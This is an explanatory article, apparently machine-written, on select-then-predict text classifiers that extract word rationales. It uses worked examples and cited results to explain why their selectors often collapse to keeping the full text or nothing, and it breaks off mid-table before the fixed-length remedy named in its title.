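# Text classifiers that select all of their input or none of it as the explanation, and the fixed-length remedy

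## How a select-then-predict model works

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads a document and keeps some of its words. The second, the predictor, receives only the kept words and outputs a label. To see why the model labelled a film review negative, a person can read the kept words, which researchers call the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the design for fields such as medicine, where people need to check the basis of a prediction before they act on it. The design is still in use. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, build both networks from BERT, a pretrained language model. Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, apply a related design, whose selector picks whole passages, to texts of nearly a million tokens (words or pieces of words).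 The design's weakness is that training often produces a selector that keeps every word or none.

The more common way to explain an existing classifier is to give each input word an importance score, usually shown as a heatmap. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that these scores can mislead, because a modern network's representation of a word includes information from the words around it. A high score on one word may therefore reflect several others. A select-then-predict model avoids this problem by removing the unselected words before the text reaches the predictor.

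### One review, from words to label

One example is a ten-word beer review, "pours a dull brown but the taste is truly wonderful", labeled *positive* for taste. The beer looks poor but tastes good, so the evidence for the label is at the end.

The selector (Lei and colleagues call it the generator) reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of staying in. A program then draws a mask at random from those probabilities, as if it tossed a weighted coin for each word: 1 keeps the word and 0 removes it. The predictor (their "encoder") receives what is left. With invented probabilities, one draw might look like this:

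| | pours | a | dull | brown | but | the | taste | is | truly | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor's input | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | truly | wonderful |

The rationale is "truly wonderful", the selection rate (the share of words kept) is 0.2, and the predictor outputs *positive* from those two words. About 19% of draws would produce this mask. Another draw might add "taste" or drop "truly". The mask is drawn at random only during training. Afterwards, Bastings, Aziz and Titov take the most likely value for each word in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019).

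Implementations differ in how they select words and how they remove the rest. Lei and colleagues tried two selectors. One decides whether to keep each word separately, given the text, and the other is recurrent, so each decision also depends on the earlier ones. Dai and Goebel replace every removed word with a vector of zeros, which leaves the kept words in their original positions.

The only supervision during training is the label of the whole document, which doesn't show which words the selector should choose. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem, because the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent.

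### The cost that training minimises

Lei and colleagues train both networks together to minimise one quantity:

cost = prediction loss + λ1 × (number of kept words) + λ2 × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The prediction loss measures how far the predictor's output is from the true label. Lei and colleagues predict star ratings, scaled from 0 to 1, and use the squared error. Models that predict classes usually use cross-entropy, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. This term pushes the selector to keep words that are sufficient to predict the label.

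The λ1 term is the length penalty. Without it, as Bastings and colleagues note, nothing prevents the selector from passing on the whole text, which would make the model an ordinary classifier. The λ2 term penalises each switch between dropped and kept words, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

To see how the terms interact, suppose the reviewer gave the taste five stars, a target of 1. Let λ1 be 0.0003 and λ2 be 0.0006, which are in the range that Lei and colleagues used. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.9 whenever it receives "wonderful", and 0.7, a typical rating, when it receives nothing.

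| Kept words | Prediction loss | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly wonderful | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0112 |
| taste … wonderful | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0124 |
| all ten words | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.0130 |
| no words | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |

The two-word phrase gives the lowest value of the training objective, as it should. But no term in the objective measures whether a person could make sense of the selected words. Lei and colleagues state that they assume a short selection is interpretable. λ1 sets a penalty for each selected word, not a fixed length, so the number of words selected depends on how much each one improves the prediction.

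The goal of training is to minimize the average loss over all the masks the selector might produce. A ten-word text has 1,024 possible masks. The average beer review in Lei and colleagues' experiments has about 145 words, and so more than 10^43 possible masks. No program can add up the loss for that many, so training has to use a sample of them.

Sampling makes the selector hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, so that training can move the weights in the direction that lowers it. But if the probability for "truly" rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the sampled entry almost always stays at 1 and the loss does not change, so no useful gradient reaches the selector. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that samples a few masks, computes the loss for each, and shifts the selector's probabilities away from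 masks with a high loss and towards those with a low one. (It averages loss × ∇ log p(mask | text) over the samples.) These averages are right in the long run but noisy, because a single number scores the whole mask and doesn't show how much each word contributed. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, describe such methods as less stable and slow to converge. Another approach, reparameterisation, replaces the binary choice with a smooth function that combines the selector's output with noise from a fixed source and whose result can lie close to 0 or 1. A small change in the selector's output then makes a small change in the mask, so ordinary gradients can pass. In the popular Gumbel-softmax version, a "temperature" controls how close the values fall to 0 or 1, and Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1 during training.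 Bastings and colleagues designed an alternative, HardKuma, which often produces exact zeros and ones and is smooth in between.

### The beer-review result

Lei and colleagues tested the design on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately but write one text about all of them. A rationale for the appearance rating should therefore come from the sentences about appearance. Annotators had marked which aspect each sentence covers in 994 reviews. Precision is the share of selected words that are in sentences about the right aspect.

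The ratings for different aspects rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance rating from praise of the smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen to weaken the correlation. This did not work well enough for taste, so they left it out, and their results do not cover the aspect that the ten-word sample review is about.

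They compared their two selectors with a support vector machine (SVM) and an attention model. The SVM is a simpler classifier that here scores single words and word pairs. The attention model is a network that learns a weight for each word, so one can extract the words with the highest weights.

| Aspect | Share of words selected | Precision: SVM | Precision: attention model | Precision: selector, separate choices | Precision: selector, recurrent |
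|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13% (recurrent selector: 14%) | 38.3% | 80.6% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 21.6% | 88.4% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Palate | 7% | 24.9% | 65.3% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

For the appearance aspect, the recurrent selector reached 96.3% precision while selecting 14% of the words, compared with 80.6% for attention at 13%, even though it was trained without annotated sentences. In a separate run on all aspects, a model that kept few words had a prediction error close to that of a network that read the full text. It seemed that a classifier could show the evidence for its predictions with almost no loss of accuracy.

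The result deserves some caution because precision is measured by sentence, so even a selected "the" counts as correct if it is in the right one. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) also call the task relatively easy, because a beer review often covers each aspect in a single sentence that is clearly positive or negative. The selector therefore mostly needs to find the sentence on the right topic.

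The selection rates also came from the experimenters. Lei and colleagues chose λ1 from the values 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 so that the rationales would be "neither too long nor too short", and matched the baselines to a similar length. That is a fair way to compare methods, but the 14% reflects a person's view of how long a rationale should be rather than a length learned in training.

Later reruns gave mixed results. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the model and got 94.8% precision for appearance at a selection rate of 13%, close to the original, and their HardKuma version reached 98.1% at the same rate. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which treats the task as classification, reports only 75.0% for the standard design at a selection rate of 14.7%. It also cites an earlier result of 40.0% at 10% with BERT as the underlying network. The set-ups differ too much for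 a direct comparison, but the high precision reported in 2016 evidently does not carry over to every version of the task or to every network.

### What counts as a good rationale

Precision on beer reviews measures only part of what one might want from a rationale. Researchers distinguish several properties, and a rationale can have one without the others.

**Sufficiency** means that a model can predict the label about as well from the selected text alone as from the whole text. Under Yu and colleagues' definition, the label probabilities given the rationale equal those given the full text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measure sufficiency by taking the probability that a model gives its predicted label on the full text and subtracting the probability it gives the same label on the rationale. If the full beer review yields 0.97 for *positive* and "truly wonderful" yields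 0.95, the score is 0.02. A low score is good.

An explanation is **faithful** if it shows what the model actually used for its prediction. The main advantage of the select-then-predict design is a faithfulness guarantee that Liu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion": a word that the selector dropped cannot have contributed to the predictor's output, because the predictor never received it. The guarantee does not extend to the selector, which reads all ten words of the review, so "dull" can still affect which words it keeps. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that the design does not show why the selector chose these words or how the predictor combined them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and argue that researchers should treat any claim of built-in interpretability as unproven until they have tested it.

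**Agreement with human rationales** is the overlap between the words the model selected and the words annotators marked as evidence. Suppose an annotator marked "taste is truly wonderful" and the model selected "truly wonderful". Both selected words are in the marked phrase, so precision is 1. The model found two of the four marked words, so recall is 0.5. The token F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues also use a coarser score, which counts a selected span as a match if the number of words it shares with a marked span, divided by the number of words in at least one of the two spans, exceeds 0.5. The example gives exactly 0.5, so it does not count as a match.

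High agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explanation. They can judge its plausibility, meaning how convincing it looks. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst case.

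### The datasets

Experiments on rationales use a small set of datasets. Five of the eight listed here (Movies, MultiRC, Evidence Inference, FEVER and BoolQ) belong to ERASER, the benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues assembled from existing collections with human-marked evidence. Lengths are averages in words or tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Length | Share marked as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 17 | none marked |
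| AGNews | Topic of a news item: science, sports, business or world | 30 | none marked |
| BeerAdvocate | Rating of one aspect of a beer | 145 | about 10–20% |
| Movies | Sentiment of full film reviews | 774 | 9% |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 17% |
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1% |
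| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | 7% |

The percentages in the last column depend on how the text was annotated and which version of the dataset was used. The 9% for Movies comes from training data in which annotators did not have to mark everything relevant. When DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in 50 of the reviews, the share rose to 19%, and Jain and colleagues report 31% for their version of the dataset. For Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1% to 10% when Jain and colleagues use only the articles' abstracts, which average 349 words.

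## Why selecting everything or nothing explains nothing

A selector can keep any share of a document, from none of it to all of it. These are the two extremes for the beer review, next to the useful selection:

| Selection | Mask | Predictor's input | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 | truly wonderful | 0.2 |
| Everything | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | pours a dull brown but the taste is truly wonderful | 1 |
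| Nothing | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | – | 0 |

A mask that selects all or none of a single document is not necessarily a failure, because it may be right for that document. **Full-text collapse** means that the selector keeps all or nearly all of every document in a dataset, and **empty collapse** means that it keeps nothing or nearly nothing. The definitions include "nearly" because a selector that drops only the full stops is no more useful than one that drops nothing. Jain and colleagues observed both collapses when they retrained the models of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues.

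### Why the full text is the best choice for prediction

Suppose that training minimises the prediction loss alone, with no length penalty. No selection can then do better than the full text, for these reasons:

1. Let X be the text, Z the selected words and Y the label. The lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor can reach from Z is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z) = −Σ p(z, y) ln p(y|z). It measures how uncertain the label still is, on average, to someone who knows the selected words. Liu and colleagues accordingly write the standard training goal as finding the selection with the smallest H(Y|Z).
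2. The selector computes Z from X. If it also draws the mask at random, the randomness has no connection to the label.
3. Processing a text cannot add information about its label. This is the data processing inequality, which the textbook-style introduction *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) sums up as the rule that processing can only reduce predictive power. Therefore H(Y|Z) is at least H(Y|X).
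4. If the selector keeps every word, Z is the same as X, and H(Y|Z) reaches its minimum.

A dataset of four equally common reviews illustrates the inequality. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Someone who sees both words knows the label, so the entropy is 0. If the selector keeps only the second word, "good" and "bad" each come from a positive review half of the time. The entropy then rises to ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for a fair coin toss.

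The inequality allows ties, which are common in longer texts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reviewer writes that the food is delicious and then that they like it very much. Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the other barely changes the loss. The prediction loss is never lower for a shorter selection than for the full text, but the two can be equal, and then a small influence can determine which is selected. In the cost table for the beer review, removing the length penalty but keeping the switch penalty gives "truly wonderful" a cost of 0.0106 and all ten words a cost of 0.0100, because the full text contains no switches.

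This explains the earlier remark by Bastings and colleagues that nothing prevents the selector from taking the whole input. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* likewise describes the whole text as a trivial way to satisfy the sufficiency condition. Its definition of a good rationale therefore includes a separate compactness condition, which limits the number of kept words and the number of switches. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) build compactness into the goal by looking for the *smallest* set of inputs that gives the same label probabilities as all the inputs together, since the full set would always qualify if size didn't matter.

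The argument applies only to the best possible predictor, and real networks fall short of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original, but which a reader with limited computing power can't use until someone decrypts it. Processing the message therefore creates usable information for that reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the idea to datasets, where a transformed input can be easier to learn from even though it contains nothing new. Removing distracting words might help a predictor in the same way.

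A classifier can still label a text from part of it, if the right words remain. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained BERT predictors on three kinds of input: the full text, only the evidence that humans had marked, and only the sentences picked by a selector trained on labels alone. The scores are weighted F1, in percent.

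| Dataset | Full text | Human-marked evidence | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 |
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 |

Predictors did better with the human-marked evidence than with the full text on all five tasks, so the inequality does not always hold for real predictors. But the annotators had already done the hard part, which was finding the evidence. The selector that had to find it without their help did worse than the full text on every task, by 0.4 to 7 points. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) also observe in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* that adding words to a rationale almost never hurts accuracy. For a selector that learns from labels alone, the full text is therefore usually the safest choice in practice as well as in theory.

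### A true explanation that excludes nothing

If the selector keeps all ten words of the beer review, the rationale is true, because the predictor received those ten words, and sufficient, because it is the whole text. But the guarantee that dropped words had no influence on the predictor is useless here, because the selector dropped none.

Suppose two predictors both label the review positive for taste. One relies on "wonderful", and the other relies on "brown" because brown ales happened to get high ratings in its training data. A person would want to trust the first and repair the second, but a full-text rationale shows the same ten words for both. It would also show those words if the prediction were negative. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation should help people understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs.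 The full text shows them only the inputs. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) calls a model that extracts the whole input "meaningless as an explainer".

### Scores that reward the full text

Several standard measures of explanation quality make such a rationale look good. DeYoung and colleagues pair their sufficiency score with **comprehensiveness**, which measures how much the predicted label's probability falls when the rationale is removed from the text. Suppose the predictor gives *positive* a probability of 0.97 on the whole beer review, 0.95 on "truly wonderful", 0.55 on the other eight words and 0.50 on an empty input.

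| Kept words | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| truly wonderful | 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02 | 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42 |
| all ten words | 0.97 − 0.97 = 0 | 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47 |
| no words | 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47 | 0.97 − 0.97 = 0 |

Both scores favour the full text, so reporting both doesn't help here. Reporting both is still generally sensible, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

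Rescaling sufficiency and comprehensiveness does not stop a classifier from getting the best scores by selecting everything. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, point out that both scores depend on what the model predicts from an empty input. They therefore rescale them so that an empty rationale gets 0 for sufficiency and the full text gets 1 for comprehensiveness. The best value for either rescaled score is 1, and it follows from their formulas that the full text gets 1 on both.

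Agreement with human rationales is a more independent check, but it too can favour the full text. Paranjape and colleagues computed the token F1 score for the full text and for their learned selections, in percent:

| Dataset | Full text | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | **35.1** | 27.5 |
| MultiRC | **29.1** | 24.9 |
| FEVER | 33.7 | **42.7** |
| BoolQ | 11.8 | **12.8** |
| Evidence Inference | 6.4 | **6.9** |
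| BeerAdvocate | 38.4 | **53.1** |

On Movies and MultiRC, selecting the full text agreed better with the annotators than the model's learned selection did. This is possible because the full text contains every word that the annotators marked, so its recall is always 1. Its precision is the share of the text that they marked, p, which gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). In MultiRC, annotators marked about 17% of the text, so the formula gives an F1 score of 29%, which matches the table.

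A short selection, unlike the full text, does not automatically have high recall. Paranjape and colleagues set their selector to keep about a quarter of the sentences in MultiRC. A random quarter would have a recall of about 0.25 and a precision of about 0.17, for an F1 score of roughly 20%. The learned selection scored 24.9%, so it found more evidence than chance would, but it still scored lower than the full text. Paranjape and colleagues attribute the poor results on these two datasets mainly to the low precision of the learned selections.

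In their experiments on Movies, the coarser span-based score has the same problem, giving the full text 47.3% and the learned selection 39.6%. They count a match when the overlap exceeds 0.1, whereas DeYoung and colleagues require 0.5, and the lower threshold makes it easier for a very long selection to count. Precision alone would better expose the selection of the full text. On BeerAdvocate, the full text's precision would be 10–20%, far below the 96.3% that Lei and colleagues reported for appearance. The simplest check is to publish the selection rate next to every other score.

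### When the selector keeps nothing

In an empty collapse, the predictor receives the same blank input for every document, so it must give them all the same output. The best it can do is output the class frequencies. If half of the reviews are positive, it gives *positive* a probability of 0.5 each time, and the average loss is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. With four equally common classes, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If 90% of the documents belong to one class, the loss is about 0.33 and the predictor is right 90% of the time, so accuracy can be high even when the predictor receives no text.

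The empty rationale is also true, because no word of the review influenced the predictor. But it gives a person no way to check the prediction, and the prediction is of little use anyway. On balanced classes, an empty collapse is easy to notice because accuracy falls to the level of guessing, whereas accuracy stays high in a full-text collapse.

Low accuracy is a less reliable sign of an empty selection when the model has a second source of information. In MultiRC, the model receives a question and a proposed answer along with the passage. In Evidence Inference, it receives a question along with the article. Jain and colleagues let the selector choose words only from the passage or article, and the predictor always sees the question. Paranjape and colleagues also leave the question unmasked because they assume the predictor needs it. The predictor can therefore still use the question when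 the selection is empty.

In one MultiRC item that Jain and colleagues print, the question asks for the only difference between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image, and the proposed answer is "It is exactly the same". This answer contradicts the question's premise that there is a difference, so a predictor could reject it without any of the passage.

Results from DeYoung and colleagues fit this account. When they trained Lei and colleagues' model on MultiRC without human-marked evidence, its selections had no overlap with the words that annotators marked. They flag this as a case where training degenerated. Yet the model's macro-averaged F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 0.648. A version that also learned from human-marked evidence scored 0.655, as did a different BERT-based model that read the whole passage. On Evidence Inference, the model without human-marked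 evidence again had zero overlap and scored 0.461. A model that always gives the same answer would score about 0.33 with two equally common classes and 0.17 with three.

Zero overlap most likely means that the selector kept almost nothing and that the predictor relied mostly on the question and, in MultiRC, the proposed answer. A selector could in principle keep only irrelevant words, but even a modest random share of each passage would have included some marked words by chance. If the predictor did rely mostly on the question and proposed answer, the rationale shown was blank or irrelevant, and the explanation left out the text behind the prediction. Training a predictor on the question alone would show how much of the score comes from the question.

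### When everything or nothing is the right selection

Some documents do need a selection rate of 1. In the review "not good", neither word is enough on its own, so the smallest sufficient selection is the whole text. Short texts are more likely to need a high selection rate. Carton, Rathore and Tan report that human rationales cover 34.6% of the words in SST, whose texts are single sentences, compared with 11.3% in full film reviews. They derived the SST rationales from ratings of individual phrases.

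Other documents have no evidence to select. Carton, Mei and Resnick trained a model to find personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. The model should highlight any attack in a comment, and highlight little or nothing if there is none. The predictor therefore needs a sensible output for an empty input. With the usual random starting values, that output is about 0.5, which would give a blank comment an even chance of being an attack. The researchers set the predictor's bias, a constant in its last layer, to −2.94, which lowers the output for an empty input to 0.05. This made "no attack" the default, so the selector only had to find evidence of an attack. The change improved the model's performance.

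In the 2020 analysis by Carton and colleagues, human rationales cover about 35% of the text in comments with an attack and less than 5% in comments without one. For the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the human rationale is empty. Its sufficiency score before rescaling is 0.971, where 1 is best, because the model predicts "no attack" from an empty input. After rescaling, any empty rationale scores 0, even when it is the correct one. Neither score distinguishes a selector that selects nothing because the comment contains no attack from one that never selects anything.

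When a selector keeps all or none of a single document, no score for that document can show whether the selector is working or has collapsed, because the mask is the same either way. Comparing documents can reveal the difference. A working selector keeps both words of "not good" but only two of the ten in the beer review, and it keeps several words of an insult but none of a friendly comment. A collapsed selector keeps everything in all of these documents or nothing in any of them. Variation across documents is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a selector works, since a selector could also fail by keeping everything for one class and nothing for the other.

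The second thing to check is accuracy, which should be measured separately for each class. If the selector has good reason to select nothing from harmless comments, the model still detects the attacks in the others, but if it selects nothing from any comment, the model misses every attack. Overall accuracy may stay high even then if attacks are rare.

When a selector keeps the full text, accuracy is high whether or not the selector has collapsed, so one must also check whether accuracy stays high as words are removed. The 2020 paper by Carton and colleagues does this with a "fidelity curve", which shows how sufficiency changes as one removes more of a rationale's words at random. For "not good", removing either word reduces the prediction to chance. For the full text of the beer review, one could remove "pours", "a" and "but" without any effect, and the curve would stay flat until "wonderful"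 was removed. A long flat stretch means that the selector kept words the predictor didn't need. The test also works for a dataset in which every review has two words and needs both. The selection rate would be 1, as in a full-text collapse, but removing either word would lower accuracy.

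## Why training ends at one extreme

Lei and colleagues added the length penalty to stop the selector from keeping the full text. If the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, keeping everything still gives the lowest loss, and if λ is too large, keeping nothing does. Some values in between should lead to a short rationale, but their range can be very narrow or nonexistent, and even when it is wide, training can fail to find a short rationale.

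### When a penalty can favour a short selection

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a selector must keep either none of the text, the best 20% of it, or all of it. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the share of the text kept. With two equally common classes, the prediction loss is 0.69 when the predictor receives nothing. A well-trained predictor gets a loss of 0.30 from the best 20% and 0.25 from the full text.

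| Share kept | Prediction loss | Cost if λ = 0.03 | Cost if λ = 0.5 | Cost if λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.306 | **0.40** | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.25 | **0.28** | 0.75 | 2.75 |

The short selection has a lower total loss than the full text when 0.30 + 0.2λ < 0.25 + λ, or λ > 0.0625. It has a lower total loss than the empty selection when 0.30 + 0.2λ < 0.69, or λ < 1.95. The upper limit is about 31 times the lower one, so even a rough guess at λ will probably work.

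Early in training, however, the predictor can't yet do much with a fifth of a text. The window for λ shrinks quickly as the loss from the short selection rises:

| Loss from the best 20% | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0625 | 1.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.4375 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the loss with 20% of the text selected is 0.60, λ has to be right to within about 3%. If that loss is 0.65, no value of λ makes the 20% the best choice, because λ would have to be both above 0.50 and below 0.20. Instead, the full text minimizes the objective when λ is below 0.44, and the empty selection does when λ is above that.

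The general condition follows from the same two comparisons. Let s be the share that the short selection keeps, and let L₀, Lₛ and L₁ be the losses from no text, the short selection and the full text. Some λ favours the short selection only if

Lₛ < (1 − s) L₀ + s L₁

On a graph of loss against the share of input kept, the right-hand side is the height at s of the straight line joining the two extremes. In the illustration, that height is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.602, so a loss of 0.60 is just below the line and a loss of 0.65 is above it.

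The line also describes selectors that keep some documents whole and discard the rest. A selector that keeps the full text of one document in five and nothing of the other four would have an average selection rate of 0.2 and an average loss of 0.602. If keeping the best fifth of every document gives a higher loss than that, it uses the same amount of text less effectively, and no λ will make it the best option.

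When there are more than three options, a selection can minimize the sum of the loss and the weighted penalty only if it lies below the line between any shorter option and any longer one. *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms* (2020) describes this as a general limit of minimizing such a sum. If the loss is not convex, this method can't reach the parts of the trade-off curve that bulge upwards, and several solutions can correspond to the same weight. In the illustration, keeping everything and keeping nothing have the same total at λ = 0.44.

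A penalty weight is therefore a poor way to specify a length. With the well-trained predictor, λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.5 both give a selection rate of 20%. With the weakest one, raising λ from 0.43 to 0.45 drops the rate from 100% to 0%. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), which is about removing parts of neural networks rather than words from texts, criticizes penalties on similar grounds and recommends setting a maximum share directly. Jain and colleagues had to search for penalty weights again whenever they wanted a different rationale length.

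The condition may also explain why Lei and colleagues could get sensible lengths on beer reviews with only three values of λ1. One sentence about the right aspect predicts the rating almost as well as the whole review, so the short selection is far below the line. For the sample beer review, with the losses invented earlier and λ2 at 0.0006, selecting "truly wonderful" gives a lower total loss than selecting everything or nothing for any λ1 from 0.000075 to about 0.04. This range would be much narrower for a task whose evidence is harder to use.

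### What the switch penalty adds

Jain and colleagues used a gentler length penalty when they retrained Lei and colleagues' model. It charges only for the part of a selection that exceeds a desired share d:

λ1 × max(0, share kept − d)

With d = 0.2, an empty selection no longer has a lower penalty than one that keeps 20%. The upper limit on λ disappears, and the short selection wins whenever λ1 is above 0.0625, 0.4375 or 0.50 for the three losses in the illustration. Jain and colleagues drew λ1 at random between 0.01 and 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 60% of draws are above 0.0625, but only 15% are above 0.50. If the predictor can't use fragments well, the full text would still win for most draws.

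This penalty should not cause empty selections, yet Jain and colleagues got those too. The switch penalty probably contributed, because it is zero at both extremes. In their version, λ2 multiplies the number of switches divided by the number of gaps between words, and they tried values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Suppose a selector keeps 20 separate words of a 100-word text. That makes 40 switches in 99 gaps, so with λ2 = 1 the penalty is about 0.40. Adding this to even a good loss of 0.30 gives 0.70, slightly more than the 0.69 for keeping nothing. The penalty for a single 20-word span would be only 0.02, but a selector has to learn where to place the span.

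At the start of training, the selector cannot yet tell useful words from useless ones, and its masks are close to random. If it keeps each word independently with probability p, two neighbouring words differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With λ2 = 2, the average switch penalty at p = 0.5 is 1.0, more than the entire loss from guessing. Training can reduce this penalty quickly by raising all the probabilities or lowering them all, long before the selector learns which words are useful.

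### Noisy gradients and unfamiliar fragments

Even when some λ favours a short selection, training has to find it. With REINFORCE, the average push on a word's keep probability p is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average cost when the word is kept − average cost when it is dropped)

For most words in a 145-word review, the prediction loss barely depends on whether the selector keeps them, so sampling noise easily hides their effect. The length penalty adds the same small amount for every kept word, so over many words and samples it consistently pushes the selector toward keeping fewer words, while the prediction loss's effects on individual words are still mostly noise.

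Jain and colleagues measured how much this training varies by repeating it with the same settings but five different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and random draws. When Lei and colleagues' model kept the 20% of words with the highest scores, its macro F1 on SST ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Jain and colleagues' own method, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, ranged from 0.80 to 0.82.

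The factor p(1 − p) also makes an extreme hard to leave. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the push is about 250 times weaker. If every word of a 145-word review has a keep probability of 0.001, about 86% of the sampled masks are empty, and "wonderful" reaches the predictor about once in a thousand draws. The selector then gets almost no evidence that keeping the word would help. Similarly, when p is near 1, almost no draw shows how well the predictor would do with less text.

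The predictor contributes to the problem because it has to learn to read fragments. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a model has not learned this. They trained networks on strings of 17 random binary digits, each followed by an equals sign and whichever digit was more common. One network was trained only on complete strings, while another was also trained on strings with random symbols removed. Both did equally well on complete strings. But the first network should have become less certain of the answer when given only a few digits, and it did not.

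GPT-2, a pretrained language model, had a similar fault. When its only input was the word "the" at some position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Further training on text with words randomly removed fixed this without harming its performance on complete text. These models predict the next word or symbol rather than classify documents, but a classifier can have the same problem, because good performance on whole texts does not determine what a network does with pieces of them.

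A predictor trained mostly on long selections may thus have a loss of 0.60 or 0.65 on a good short selection, where one trained on short selections would have a loss of 0.30. The selector then keeps more text, so the predictor is trained even less on short selections. Researchers call this mutual adaptation to a poor selection interlocking. Pretrained networks may be especially slow to adapt. Jain and colleagues warn that replacing removed words with zeros can harm the training of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, particularly when the lower layers stay fixed. In their own experiments, they adjusted only the top two layers.

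### How often selectors collapse

Jain and colleagues retrained two models, Lei and colleagues' and HardKuma, and reported that both "tend to degenerate". For Lei and colleagues' model, they ran 20 hyperparameter searches per dataset, each with different penalty weights, and plotted the resulting lengths for three datasets. In many cases the selector did not reach the desired length and kept either the entire document or no tokens.

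Guerreiro and Martins saw the same two outcomes in three variants of Lei and colleagues' model. The first used plain REINFORCE, the second subtracted a moving average from the loss to reduce gradient noise, and the third replaced REINFORCE with Gumbel-softmax. All three used small recurrent networks instead of BERT, so the collapse doesn't depend on a large pretrained model.

Bastings and colleagues tried changing the penalty instead. They used Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts λ during training to bring the average selection rate to a target. With ordinary binary masks and REINFORCE, this was unstable, and they give the selection of all words as an example. Their HardKuma model combines such a target with reparameterised gradients. Together, the experiments cover four combinations:

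| | Fixed penalty weight | Weight adjusted towards a target length |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Everything or nothing (Jain and colleagues; Guerreiro and Martins) | Unstable, for example all words kept (Bastings and colleagues) |
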